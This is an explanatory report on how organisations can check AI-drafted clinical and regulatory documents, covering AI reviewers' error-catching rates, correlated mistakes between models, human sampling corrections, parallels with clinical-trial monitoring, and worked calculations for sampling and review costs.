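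An AI reviewer can catch an error even when the model that wrote the text showed no uncertainty, because it can compare "eight" with the table and find "eleven". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested such a reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart disease guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, looked up the five most relevant guideline passages for each claim, and decided whether they supported or refuted it. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times.

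They then audited all 606 flags by hand, and a physician reviewed every error they thought was real. They confirmed 284 of the flags (47%). Another 235 were wrong because the claim was consistent with the guideline. The remaining 87 came from differences between sources or between editions of a guideline.

A person reading these flags would find a real error about every second time, which is a good use of their time. The errors the reviewer passed are a bigger problem. The physician checked 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts, and found five wrong. After weighting for how they had chosen the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. Together, these figures imply a targeting accuracy of

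284 / (284 + 452) = 39%

The estimate of 452 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 95 to 963), so the targeting accuracy could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

Masimov and colleagues report a more favorable result, with genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers after the system had rewritten the claims it refuted. But they counted only claims that the AI reviewer still refuted at the end, so the figure omits every error the reviewer had accepted. The rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors they counted in the final answers, which is a good reason to send flags to a person and not straight back to a model.

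A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit confirmed, and three runs of the same check together caught 71% to 80%. The true shares are lower, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged. A run cost less than two cents per question, so repeating it is an easy way to catch more errors if people have time to review the extra false alarms.

### The scribe census

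An AI reviewer also needs a rule for what counts as an error, and the wording of that rule can greatly affect the results. The best evidence for this is Fox and colleagues' census of three AI scribes.

The three products produced 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. An AI model checked each note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of failure in 11 of those checks, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these as important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. After this, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. In one note, the scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took.

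The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system would normally supply. Without those errors, the share of notes with a finding falls to 24.8%.

Two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the study, checked only 33 of the 618 findings and upheld 32. The researchers' firm, Composo, sells AI evaluation tools, but they didn't use its products for the count. Nobody audited the 7,780 candidates that the first model discarded as unimportant, and nobody knows how many errors it never flagged, so the share of all errors that the 618 findings represent is unknown.

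The earlier comparison of strict and lenient instructions used 1,295 of these candidates and the harsher of the two models. The choice of instruction also affected how many notes had a finding, and so how long people would need to check the results.

| | Told to refute if defensible | Told to keep what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates upheld | 121 (9.3%) | 1,023 (79.0%) |
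| Notes with at least one finding | 27.8% | 96.5% |
| Time to check the findings at six minutes each | 12 hours | 102 hours |

The results also depended on the model. With the strict instruction, the other company's model upheld 17.8% of the candidates and flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as the harsher model did.

### What this means for a threshold

A rule such as "a person checks every passage the AI reviewer flags" therefore doesn't fix how much people check. If the vendor rewrites one sentence of the instruction, the number of flagged passages could grow eightfold or shrink to an eighth, even if the drafts stay the same. A drop in flags might mean that the drafting has improved, or only that someone has updated the reviewer. A company that uses such a rule should keep the instruction and model version fixed, plant errors in drafts to measure how many the reviewer catches,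 and repeat the test after any change.

The clinicians saw 13 of the rejected candidates and judged all of them to be real errors, so the strict instruction isn't simply better than the lenient one. The lenient review kept everything the panel had kept in the sample and added 889 more candidates. Nobody has sorted these, but some are probably errors that matter and many are probably trivial.

Loosening the instruction may also do nothing to help the reviewer distinguish faulty texts from sound ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave an AI reviewer 156 short clinical texts that each contained one error labelled by physicians, and 144 texts without errors. Telling it to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the share of faulty texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of sound texts it flagged from 52.8% to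 72.9%. When the researchers set the cut-off so that only 10% of sound texts were flagged, the reviewer caught 51.3% of errors with either instruction. It had no source to compare these texts with, so it might do better with one. However, such reviewers did little better than chance at detecting missing content even with the source. The cut-offs that worked on the researchers' own test notes also did not work on notes from real scribes.

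A company could avoid a fixed cut-off by ranking the passages and sending reviewers as many as they have time to read. With ten hours available and six minutes per passage, they would read the 100 most suspicious. This makes the workload predictable, but the ranking may still favour certain kinds of error. In the census, the strict panel upheld 32% of the suspected errors in doses and measured values, but only 4.5% of those where a note recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite. For example, a note recorded an ECG as performed when the clinic still had to book it. The panel could settle a dose by looking at the transcript, but deciding whether a note had overstated a plan or possibility took more judgement. Separate quotas for numbers and interpretations would stop the numbers from using up all the reviewers' time.

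### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model is a weak check on the first if it would make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some overlap is natural because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

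Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error. The two results can be reconciled because Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, and the other model may have answered many of those questions correctly. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which allowed far more than three wrong answers. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's errors, but if it also gets a question wrong, it may well give the same wrong answer.

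This also limits what a company gains from a panel of AI reviewers. If the errors of n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to validate labels for online shopping, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 versions of its judges. That makes the 21 worth about 2.6 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so adding any number of similar judges would never bring the total above 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helps more than adding another prompt.

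Other panels did about as badly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a claim against its source. The nine were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5, and varying the model family, prompt style or training run didn't eliminate the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

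Giving the reviewer the source seems to help a great deal. Masimov and colleagues had a second model, which they describe as independent, recheck the first reviewer's decisions. It was GPT-5.4, the same model that had written the answers. Yet when given the guideline passages, it rejected 234 of the 284 confirmed errors in its own answers. The test was fairly easy, since the first reviewer had already caught all of these errors, but it suggests that a model can correct a false memory by reading the source. It is less likely to correct a misreading, because it may misread the same table twice.

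Disagreement between the two reviewers also helped locate errors. The second disputed 11 of the 300 claims that the first had accepted. The physician found three of those 11 wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims checked. At those rates, a person who read only the disputed 4% would find about a third of the errors in all the accepted claims. That share is little more than a guess, because the sample contained only five errors, but reading the disputed claims would take very little time.

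### Correcting the error rate with a human sample

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) explains a method that a company could use to estimate how many errors its drafts contain, even if it can't find them all. An AI reviewer rates every item, and people rate a random sample to correct for the AI's false alarms and missed errors. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is the share of all items the AI flagged, plus the share of the sample that people flagged, minus the share of the sample that the AI flagged.

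Suppose an AI reviewer flags 200 of the 4,000 claims in ten reports, or 5%. People then check 400 claims chosen at random. The AI had flagged 18 of these (4.5%), and people find that 14 are wrong (3.5%). The AI's rate was one percentage point too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is

5% − 1% = 4%

The sample alone would have given an estimate of 3.5%, but by chance it included slightly fewer flagged claims than average. Using the AI's ratings of all 4,000 claims corrects for that. The method works however bad the AI is, because people choose the sample at random. But it treats the human ratings as the truth, so if reviewers miss a third of the errors they read, the estimate will be about a third too low.

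The better the AI predicts the human ratings, the fewer of them the company needs. If it wants the precision of n* human ratings and the AI rates N items, Kim's formula for the number of human ratings rearranges to

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain. To match 200 human ratings with R² at 0.7 and 2,000 AI ratings, people need to rate only 65 items. More AI ratings hardly help after that, since n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which here is 60.

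An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for finding rare errors. The counts from the heart disease study imply an R² of about 0.16 for its AI reviewer. At that value, the same 2,000 AI ratings would reduce the human work only from 200 items to 171. A company should measure R² in a pilot before it counts on a large reduction in human work. It can also have people rate more of the kinds of items that the AI rates badly. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second.

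Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used a similar correction in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* to check software they had developed for California prosecutors. The software removes names and mentions of race from police reports before prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. An AI critic searched the results for anything the software had missed. Since the critic might miss the same things as the software, the researchers corrected the critic's count with a small random sample of human labels. They estimated that 3.3% of the narratives still contained something the law requires the software to remove.

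That comes to about 35 of the 1,067 narratives tested. The number can help a prosecutor's office decide whether to adopt the software, but it doesn't show which narratives those are. The ten reports in the example have the same problem. A rate of 4% means about 160 wrong claims, and people have found 14 of them. Some of the others are among the 200 claims that the AI flagged, and the rest are among the 3,800 that it passed. The company now has good grounds for holding the reports back, but someone still has to find the errors before the company can correct them.

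## Where AI text differs from trial data

Sponsors can leave many trial data unchecked partly because random errors tend to average out and a doubtful value can be checked against the original record. Problems also tend to cluster at particular sites, which often look different from the rest. An AI draft lacks some of these protections, though an organisation can restore several of them.

### Errors that average out

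If a nurse in a trial with 1,000 patients per group enters a blood pressure of 124 instead of 142, the group's average falls by 0.018 mmHg, too little to change anyone's view of the drug. With more errors, the damage depends on whether they mostly push the average in the same direction.

| Patients with an 18 mmHg error | Typical shift in the average if the errors are random | Shift if they all go the same way |
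|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 mmHg | 0.18 mmHg |
| 100 | 0.18 mmHg | 1.8 mmHg |
| 1,000 | 0.57 mmHg | 18 mmHg |

A shift of 1.8 mmHg in one group could make a useless drug look mildly effective. Random errors would typically shift the average by less than a third of that, even if every patient's data contained one. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* concludes that random errors cause almost no bias in large enough randomised trials. Brosteanu and colleagues cite two publications suggesting that corrections from source data verification hardly change trial outcomes. In the British cancer trial with two databases, the survival result barely changed, but the tumour response result did change.

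Random errors can still hide a real effect, including a harm. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pools studies published up to 2008 and finds errors in 6.57% of the values that staff copied out of medical records. It concludes that error rates in the range it found could mean a trial needs at least 20% more patients to have the same chance of detecting an effect. If 10% of patients on a drug and 5% on placebo have a bad reaction, and staff miss a fifth of the reactions in each group, the recorded difference shrinks from five percentage points to four.

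Some trial errors don't average out. A drug can injure a patient who should never have joined the trial, even if the average result is good, and one unreported adverse event may have been the only sign of a rare danger. Risk-based plans therefore usually keep eligibility and serious adverse events among the data that monitors check most. Mistakes in assigning patients to treatments usually affect few people, but *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* describes trials where they were so widespread that journals had to correct or retract the results.

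Claims in a document are more like these exceptions, because a doctor may act on a single stated dose. According to *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), adding true claims to a document with a few false ones makes it more likely to pass a fixed number of checks, so passing is weaker evidence that all its claims are true.

Random errors average out only when nobody acts on a single output. If a model sorts 10,000 patient comments into categories and the company uses only the totals, random sorting errors matter much less, and checking a sample is a sensible way to find out whether the errors are biased. For a single figure such as a dose, the closest substitute for averaging is to compare the places where it is repeated. A study report often states its main figures several times, and software can check whether they match. A mismatch proves that at least one is wrong, but a match is only weak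 evidence that the figure is right, because the model may have copied its own earlier mistake.

### Claims without an original record

A monitor should be able to check a value on a case report form against its source. Sometimes the source does not settle whether the value is correct, as when doctors and monitors read the same tumour scans differently. This problem is much more common in AI-drafted reports, because their claims range from copied numbers to opinions.

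| Claim | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Eleven participants in the treatment group had a serious adverse event | One cell of a table |
| Serious adverse events were twice as common in the treatment group | Two cells and a calculation |
| Most participants who left early did so because of side effects | Several tables, and a rule for what counts as a side effect |
| The drug was generally well tolerated | No single record |

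Checking a copied number takes more than finding it in the source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. A drafting tool that takes "eight" from the placebo column makes the same kind of mistake.

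Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that tests whether the words around a number match its supposed source. It cleared 85 claims (23%), and human labellers could trace 78 of them. Most of the claims it didn't clear were traceable too, so failing the check is poor evidence that a number is wrong. A company could use such a checker to reduce the number of routine figures its reviewers check, but seven mistakes in 85 is far too many for doses.

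Claims further down the table take longer to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed people as they compared cited sentences with their sources. Checking a paraphrase took over 40% longer than checking a direct quotation. Sentences that the model had written freely, with citations found afterwards, took up to three times as long. The study used models from 2024, but a reviewer today still has to work out whether a reworded sentence means the same as its source. So if claims take six minutes to check on average, some could easily take two minutes and others an hour.

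AI drafts contain both simple factual errors and errors of interpretation. Experts who reviewed AI-drafted regulatory summaries for *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found no critical errors, but one draft had an onset time wrong by four hours, which anyone could correct from the source. The AI also claimed that effects rose with the dose where the data showed no such relationship, an error that takes someone who can interpret the data to find.

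Reviewers may disagree about whether the least checkable claims contain errors. When Fox and colleagues reviewed suspected errors in AI scribes' notes, their strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while a lenient AI reviewer upheld 88.5%. That is a twentyfold difference, compared with about eightfold for suspected errors of all kinds.

A company can make some interpretations checkable against a source by setting a rule before the results arrive. If "well tolerated" means that fewer than 5% of participants stopped treatment because of side effects, a reviewer can check it against a table. Where no sensible rule exists, a named specialist should write the sentence. Sorting the claims before review also helps. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, sorts claims by whether they need evidence and whether that evidence is beside the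 claim, elsewhere in the report or missing. A manager could use the same sorting to send copied numbers to a junior reviewer and interpretations to a statistician or doctor.

### Statements that aren't there

A case report form has a field for each item, so software can detect a missing blood pressure by its blank field. An unreported adverse event leaves no blank because nobody knows in advance how many events there will be, and ADAMON's lighter monitoring plan left more of the serious ones unreported. An omission from AI text leaves no blank either, and checking a sample of what it says can't reveal a claim that was left out.

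Omissions may be the most common error in AI clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which human reviewers classed between 54% and 86% of errors as omissions. In their own census of three scribes, the share was only 23%, largely because their panel upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions but 24.6% of suspected fabrications. They re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a doctor who reads only the medication list could still miss it.

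Study reports may have fewer omissions than notes of a conversation, but that is not a safe assumption. The experts found that group sizes, dosing schedules and control-group results were missing from the AI-drafted regulatory summaries, and judged the drafts unsuitable for submission until someone had filled the gaps.

AI reviewers are bad at finding omissions. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues removed one fact from some clinical notes and added or altered one in others, then had AI reviewers score each flawed note and its complete version against the transcript. Eight reviewer designs scored the flawed note lower for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of the missing ones, where guessing would give 50%. Omissions are probably harder to find because the note contains no false sentence for the reviewer to check.

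Doctors may not share this weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues report that in the patient-message simulation, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

AI reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
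|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The two listing methods caught 39.7% and 58.9% of the omissions that mattered most to the patient's care. They caught almost none where the note restated the missing fact in another section.

How the software combines its checks also affects how many omissions it catches. In a smaller test, averaging the checks into one score per note caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms. A typical note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact hardly changed the average. This kind of dilution protects a trial's result from individual data errors, but in these notes it made omissions harder to detect.

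A study report should be an easier case, because the statistical tables already list the deaths and serious adverse events, so nobody has to extract them from a conversation. But checking the report against the tables won't catch every omission. The report could fail to mention a serious weakness in how the trial was run, for example, so the reviewer also needs a list of topics it must cover.

### Errors that come in groups

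A monitor who finds one consent form with the wrong date next checks the site's other forms, since the same nurse probably handled them. In ADAMON, problems clustered moderately by site. If a typical site had major problems in 60% of its patients, a site one standard deviation worse would have had them in 74%, and a site one standard deviation better in 44%.

The trials themselves differed far more. The share of patients with problems ranged from 18% to 99%, partly because a complicated protocol affects every site in a trial. Similarly, a fault in the prompt or template can affect every AI-drafted report.

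Small samples are much more useful when errors are clustered. Suppose the 360 routine claims in a poor draft consist of 30 from each of 12 statistical tables, and 30 of the claims are wrong. If the model used an outdated version of one table and got all 30 of its claims wrong, a reviewer who checks one claim per table will find the problem within 12 checks and know where the other errors are. If the errors are scattered, 12 random checks will find one on average, and that error won't help the reviewer find the other 29.

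AI errors seem to cluster by product. In the census by Fox and colleagues, one AI scribe accounted for all 53 findings in a group about missing diagnoses, where the doctor had told the patient what was probably wrong and the note left it out. These omissions occurred with both of its templates and made up 41% of the findings the panel upheld against it. Another scribe produced 40 of the 44 findings in a group about invented dates, such as a calendar date for a pain that "started yesterday". A buyer who knew these patterns could check for them in every note.

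Clustering within a single document is less certain. The researchers behind the census often counted the same error more than once, so its 618 findings, which came from 177 of the 565 notes and included 18 from one note, may overstate clustering. By one estimate there were about 265 distinct errors. Scattered at random, these would have affected about 37% of notes, not much more than the actual 31%. Another way of merging duplicates gives 352 to 529 errors, which would mean much stronger clustering. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found clustering in answers to questions about documents. Among answers with at least one hallucination, the average number was four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

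After finding an error, a reviewer should therefore check claims from the same source table and claims that required the same kind of work from the model before checking nearby sentences. The random sample should also include claims from every table and section, so that it doesn't miss a whole group by chance.

A model update can make earlier samples almost useless for judging new reports. Suppose a reviewer has checked 60 of the 360 routine claims in each of ten reports and found no errors. If the reviewer would have noticed any error, the ten reports probably contain no more than about 16 errors among their 3,600 routine claims, or 0.4%. If the supplier then replaces the model, the reviewer can judge the next report only by its own sample of 60. Even if that sample has no errors, the report could still contain about 16 among its 360 routine claims, or 4.4%.

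Hospitals rarely change as abruptly as an AI model can, and a sponsor usually hears when the lead investigator leaves. The three scribes in the census displayed no version identifier, so Fox and colleagues could record only the dates when the scribes produced the notes. A company should insist on notice of any model change. It can also keep the source files for reports it has already checked and have the new model draft those reports again. This will show whether the old errors persist, but finding new kinds of error still requires checking a fresh sample.

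### Errors that look like correct text

Central monitoring can pick out a careless hospital because its data look odd beside other hospitals' data, but a wrong claim in an AI draft usually looks normal. In one consultation in the census, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the AI draft gave "500mg up to four times daily". That is half the prescribed maximum, but it is still an ordinary dose.

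Masimov and colleagues confirmed 59 distinct errors in answers about heart disease, most of them near misses of this sort. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds, 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, and eight gave the wrong class or level for a recommendation. The wording doesn't reveal such errors, and the model's own uncertainty doesn't help detect them if the model makes the same mistake every time.

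The errors become visible when a reviewer compares the text with its source. For example, anyone with the transcript open can see that the paracetamol dose is wrong. Software can also make this comparison several times and rank the claims by how many checks flag them. Masimov and colleagues searched the guidelines in four ways, and 56% of the claims that all four checks flagged were real errors, compared with 26% of those that only one flagged. A reviewer with little time could start with the claims that every check flags.

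### Where documents are easier to check

Most of the violations in ADAMON could no longer be corrected when they were found. A false sentence in a draft hasn't harmed anyone yet, and correcting it may take only a minute. Finding an error is therefore often more useful in a document than in a trial, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on ADAMON's finding that extra monitoring made little difference.

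A reviewer who finds one wrong dose can also search the report for the drug's name and check every other dose within minutes. In a trial, the same check could mean opening charts at 200 hospitals. Software can list every number in the draft with its surrounding sentence, so a reviewer looking for "11" is less likely to miss "eleven".

A company can have a second model draft the same section and compare the two versions, whereas trial staff can't retake a blood pressure reading from last March. If each draft has five wrong claims and two appear in both, the comparison exposes the other three in the first draft. It can also reveal omissions, such as a death reported in only one draft. Models do share mistakes, so agreement between the drafts is weak evidence that they are correct.

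If a reviewer has checked 100 claims in an AI-drafted report and someone regenerates the whole report to correct two of them, the other 98 may change as well. Editing only the two incorrect sentences is safer. Software can then compare the versions word by word, so that the reviewer needs to check only what changed.

These advantages are greatest before release, because afterwards other people and models may build on the document. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added synthetic AI-written material to old hospital records and had language models summarise them. Unsupported suggestions of diagnoses passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. Correcting the original note then would not remove the suggestion from the summaries already based on it.

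## A worked calculation for one document

This example uses the same draft of 400 claims, 40 of them critical. Checking every claim at six minutes each would take 40 hours, but in this example the reviewers have only 20. All the error counts, probabilities, sensitivities and costs given for this draft are illustrative. A company would use its own figures, which can reverse the answer.

### How often a random sample finds nothing

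The simplest plan ignores risk and checks 60 of the 400 claims at random. Suppose four claims are wrong. The first has a 340 in 400 chance of being among the 340 claims that nobody checks. If it is, the second has a 339 in 399 chance of being unchecked too, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all four is

(340/400) × (339/399) × (338/398) × (337/397) = 0.52

So a reviewer who never overlooks an error would still find nothing 52% of the time. A simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

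chance of finding nothing ≈ (1 − b/n)^f

where n is the number of claims, b the number checked and f the number that are wrong.

Real reviewers overlook some errors. If the reviewer's sensitivity is s, each wrong claim has a chance of s × b/n of being both sampled and noticed, so the formula becomes

(1 − s × b/n)^f

With a sensitivity of 70%, that is (1 − 0.105)^4, and the reviewer finds nothing about 64% of the time.

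| Claims checked | Finds none of the 4 errors, perfect reviewer | Finds none, reviewer who notices 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 64% |
| 120 | 24% | 39% |
| 200 | 6% | 18% |
| 400 | 0% | 1% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four errors, a perfect reviewer would have to check about 210 claims, and a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors they read would have to check about 300. If the second reviewer reads all 400 claims, they will almost always find at least one error, but they have only a 24% chance of finding all four.

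### The rule of three

If the sample has no errors, the reviewer may still want to know how high the error rate in the rest of the draft could be. Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using 3/n as the approximate upper 95% limit on the complication rate after n patients without a complication, as long as n is more than 30.

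The rule comes from asking which error rate p would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. For 60 claims,

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 4.9%

and the shortcut gives 3/60, or 5%. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In a draft of 400 claims, a rate of 5% would mean 20 errors. The exact limit is about 18, because the 60 checked claims are known to be right. If the reviewer notices only 70% of errors, 60 checks are worth about 42 perfect ones, and the limit rises to about 7%.

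Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 claims checked with no errors found. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, far more than the draft contains. Trial data are usually held to similar standards. According to SCDM, organisations commonly accept 20 to 100 errors per 10,000 fields (0.2% to 1%) for non-critical data and 0 to 10 for critical data. SCDM also describes a popular rule that sets the sample size at one more than the square root of the number of patients. For the 360 routine claims, this rule gives a sample of 20. Even if all 20 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, so this sample could not show that the draft meets the standard.

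The 5% upper limit from a clean sample of 60 is close to the worst plausible error rate, so a company that budgets for it will probably check too much. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can make later decisions worse, and recommend using whatever else is known. Suppose a full check of the previous report, drafted by the same tool, found four errors in 400 claims. Adding the 60 clean claims gives four errors in 460, or 0.9%. This is a better estimate than either 5% or zero, provided that the tool hasn't changed.

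Without such a record, the estimate depends heavily on the company's starting assumption. Two standard neutral assumptions give estimates of 1.6% and 0.8% from the same clean sample.

### How much confidence a clean sample justifies

A manager deciding whether to release the report wants to know how likely it is to be free of errors, given that the sample was clean. *More Claims, Less Evidence* calls this the predictive value of a pass. Let r be the chance, before any checking, that the document is reliable, meaning that it has no false claims, and let m be the chance that an unreliable one passes. A reliable document always passes, so Bayes' rule gives

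predictive value of a pass = r / (r + (1 − r) × m)

For a sample of 60 and four errors, m is 52%, as calculated above. If the manager starts out 50% confident that the draft is reliable, a clean sample raises that confidence to 66%.

| Chance the draft was reliable beforehand | After a clean sample, perfect reviewer | After a clean sample, reviewer who notices 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 28% |
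| 50% | 66% | 61% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |

The starting figure affects the result far more than the sample does. A company can estimate the starting figure from the share of earlier reports in which a full check found no errors, though that share will be too high if the checkers missed some.

Whether a predictive value of 66% is enough depends on how much the manager gains by releasing a reliable document and loses by releasing an unreliable one. If the gain is V and the loss is L, release makes sense when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). If an unreliable document loses four times as much as a reliable one gains, the manager needs a predictive value of at least 80%.

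*More Claims, Less Evidence* also calculates how many checks a given level of confidence requires. If an unreliable document contains two errors and the odds that a document is reliable are even beforehand, 80% confidence takes 5 checks in a document of 10 claims and 40 in one of 80. Reaching 90% takes 7 and 53 checks, respectively. By the same formula, the 400-claim draft would need 200 checks for 80% confidence and 267 for 90%. A fixed quota of, say, 20 checks per document therefore gives less confidence as documents get longer.

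Feliks Bańka and Jarosław Chudziak, who developed the model, tested it with five checks per document on artificial documents assembled from claims people had already labelled. Among documents with two unsupported claims, 22% of those with 10 claims in total passed, compared with 88% of those with 80. The predictive value of a pass fell from 82% to 53%.

The decline was much smaller, from 82% to 76%, when a fifth of the claims were unsupported whatever the document's length. In practice, longer AI drafts probably contain more errors, so holding the number of errors at two exaggerates the effect of length. But a good draft with a few errors is still the hardest kind to clear by sampling.

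A more serious limitation is that the model assumes a perfect checker. The experiments used the benchmark's own labels as the checker. However, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement even after examining every item. This wording is due to change on 15 December 2026.

Suppose an unreliable draft contains a single error and the reviewer notices 70% of errors. If the reviewer reads all 400 claims and finds nothing, the predictive value is

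0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77%

So a full check by this reviewer can't reach 80% confidence, no matter how long the company waits. A full reading by a second person could raise confidence to 92% if the two readers missed errors independently.

### Targeted or exhaustive review for one error

Random sampling treats every claim alike, whereas targeted review depends on the grading. Suppose the draft has one consequential error. With probability t, the targeting accuracy, it is among the critical claims and the reviewer is certain to read it. Otherwise, the reviewer reads it only if it falls in the random sample, which covers a share q of the other claims. If the reviewer's sensitivity is sT when reading a selection and sF when reading everything, the chances of catching the error are

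targeted: sT × [t + (1 − t) × q]

exhaustive: sF

Let sT be 90%, sF be 70%, and the sample be 20 of the 360 routine claims. Targeted review then does better if

t > (sF/sT − q) / (1 − q) = (0.778 − 0.056) / 0.944 = 76%

At the running example's targeting accuracy of 80%, targeted review catches the error 73% of the time, compared with 70% for exhaustive review. It also takes six hours instead of 40.

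| Sensitivity, targeted | Sensitivity, exhaustive | Routine claims sampled | Targeting accuracy needed to break even | Chance of catching the error if targeting accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 20 | 76% | 73% |
| 90% | 70% | 60 | 73% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 20 | 53% | 73% |
| 90% | 80% | 20 | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 20 | 100% | 57% |
| 40% | 33% | 20 | 81% | 32% |

If the two sensitivities are equal, targeted review can at best match exhaustive review, and only when every consequential error is among the critical claims. For targeted review to be more accurate, reviewers must notice more when they read less, or the company must use the saved hours for something else, such as a second reader. The evidence that reviewers notice more is indirect. The last row, where the two methods perform almost equally well, is closer to the results for doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages,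 who caught about a third of the errors.

The table also shows that a modest improvement in grading helps much more than a larger sample of routine claims. Raising the targeting accuracy from 80% to 90% would add eight or nine percentage points, while raising the sample from 20 claims to 60 adds two.

The result could be much worse if software did the targeting. The AI reviewer in the heart disease study had an estimated targeting accuracy of 39%. At that accuracy, targeted review would catch the error only 38% of the time, even with a reviewer who notices 90% of errors.

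Checking some of what the software passed gives partial protection against errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged all the errors it was capable of detecting, 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 27 reached it by adding ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, a smaller drop for the combined method.

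A company can estimate its own targeting accuracy by checking some reports in full and recording where the consequential errors were. A precise estimate needs a lot of errors. If 17 of 20 consequential errors were in claims graded critical, the estimate would be 85%, but the true figure could be from about 62% to 97%. That range includes the break-even point of 76%, so the company wouldn't know which method was better. The estimate would be too high if the full check tended to miss errors that the graders had not expected.

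### Which claims are worth the time

The comparison so far has counted errors caught, but a company also cares how much each error costs and how long it takes to find. If a claim has a probability p of being wrong and an error would cost L, releasing it unchecked has an expected cost of p × L. Checking it costs c and leaves the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost becomes c + p × (1 − s) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

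p × s × L > c

Suppose reviewers cost $100 an hour and notice 70% of errors.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $3,500 | $10 |
| How statisticians treated dropouts | 3% | $100,000 | $2,100 | $100 |
| The number of trial sites | 1% | $500 | $3.50 | $10 |
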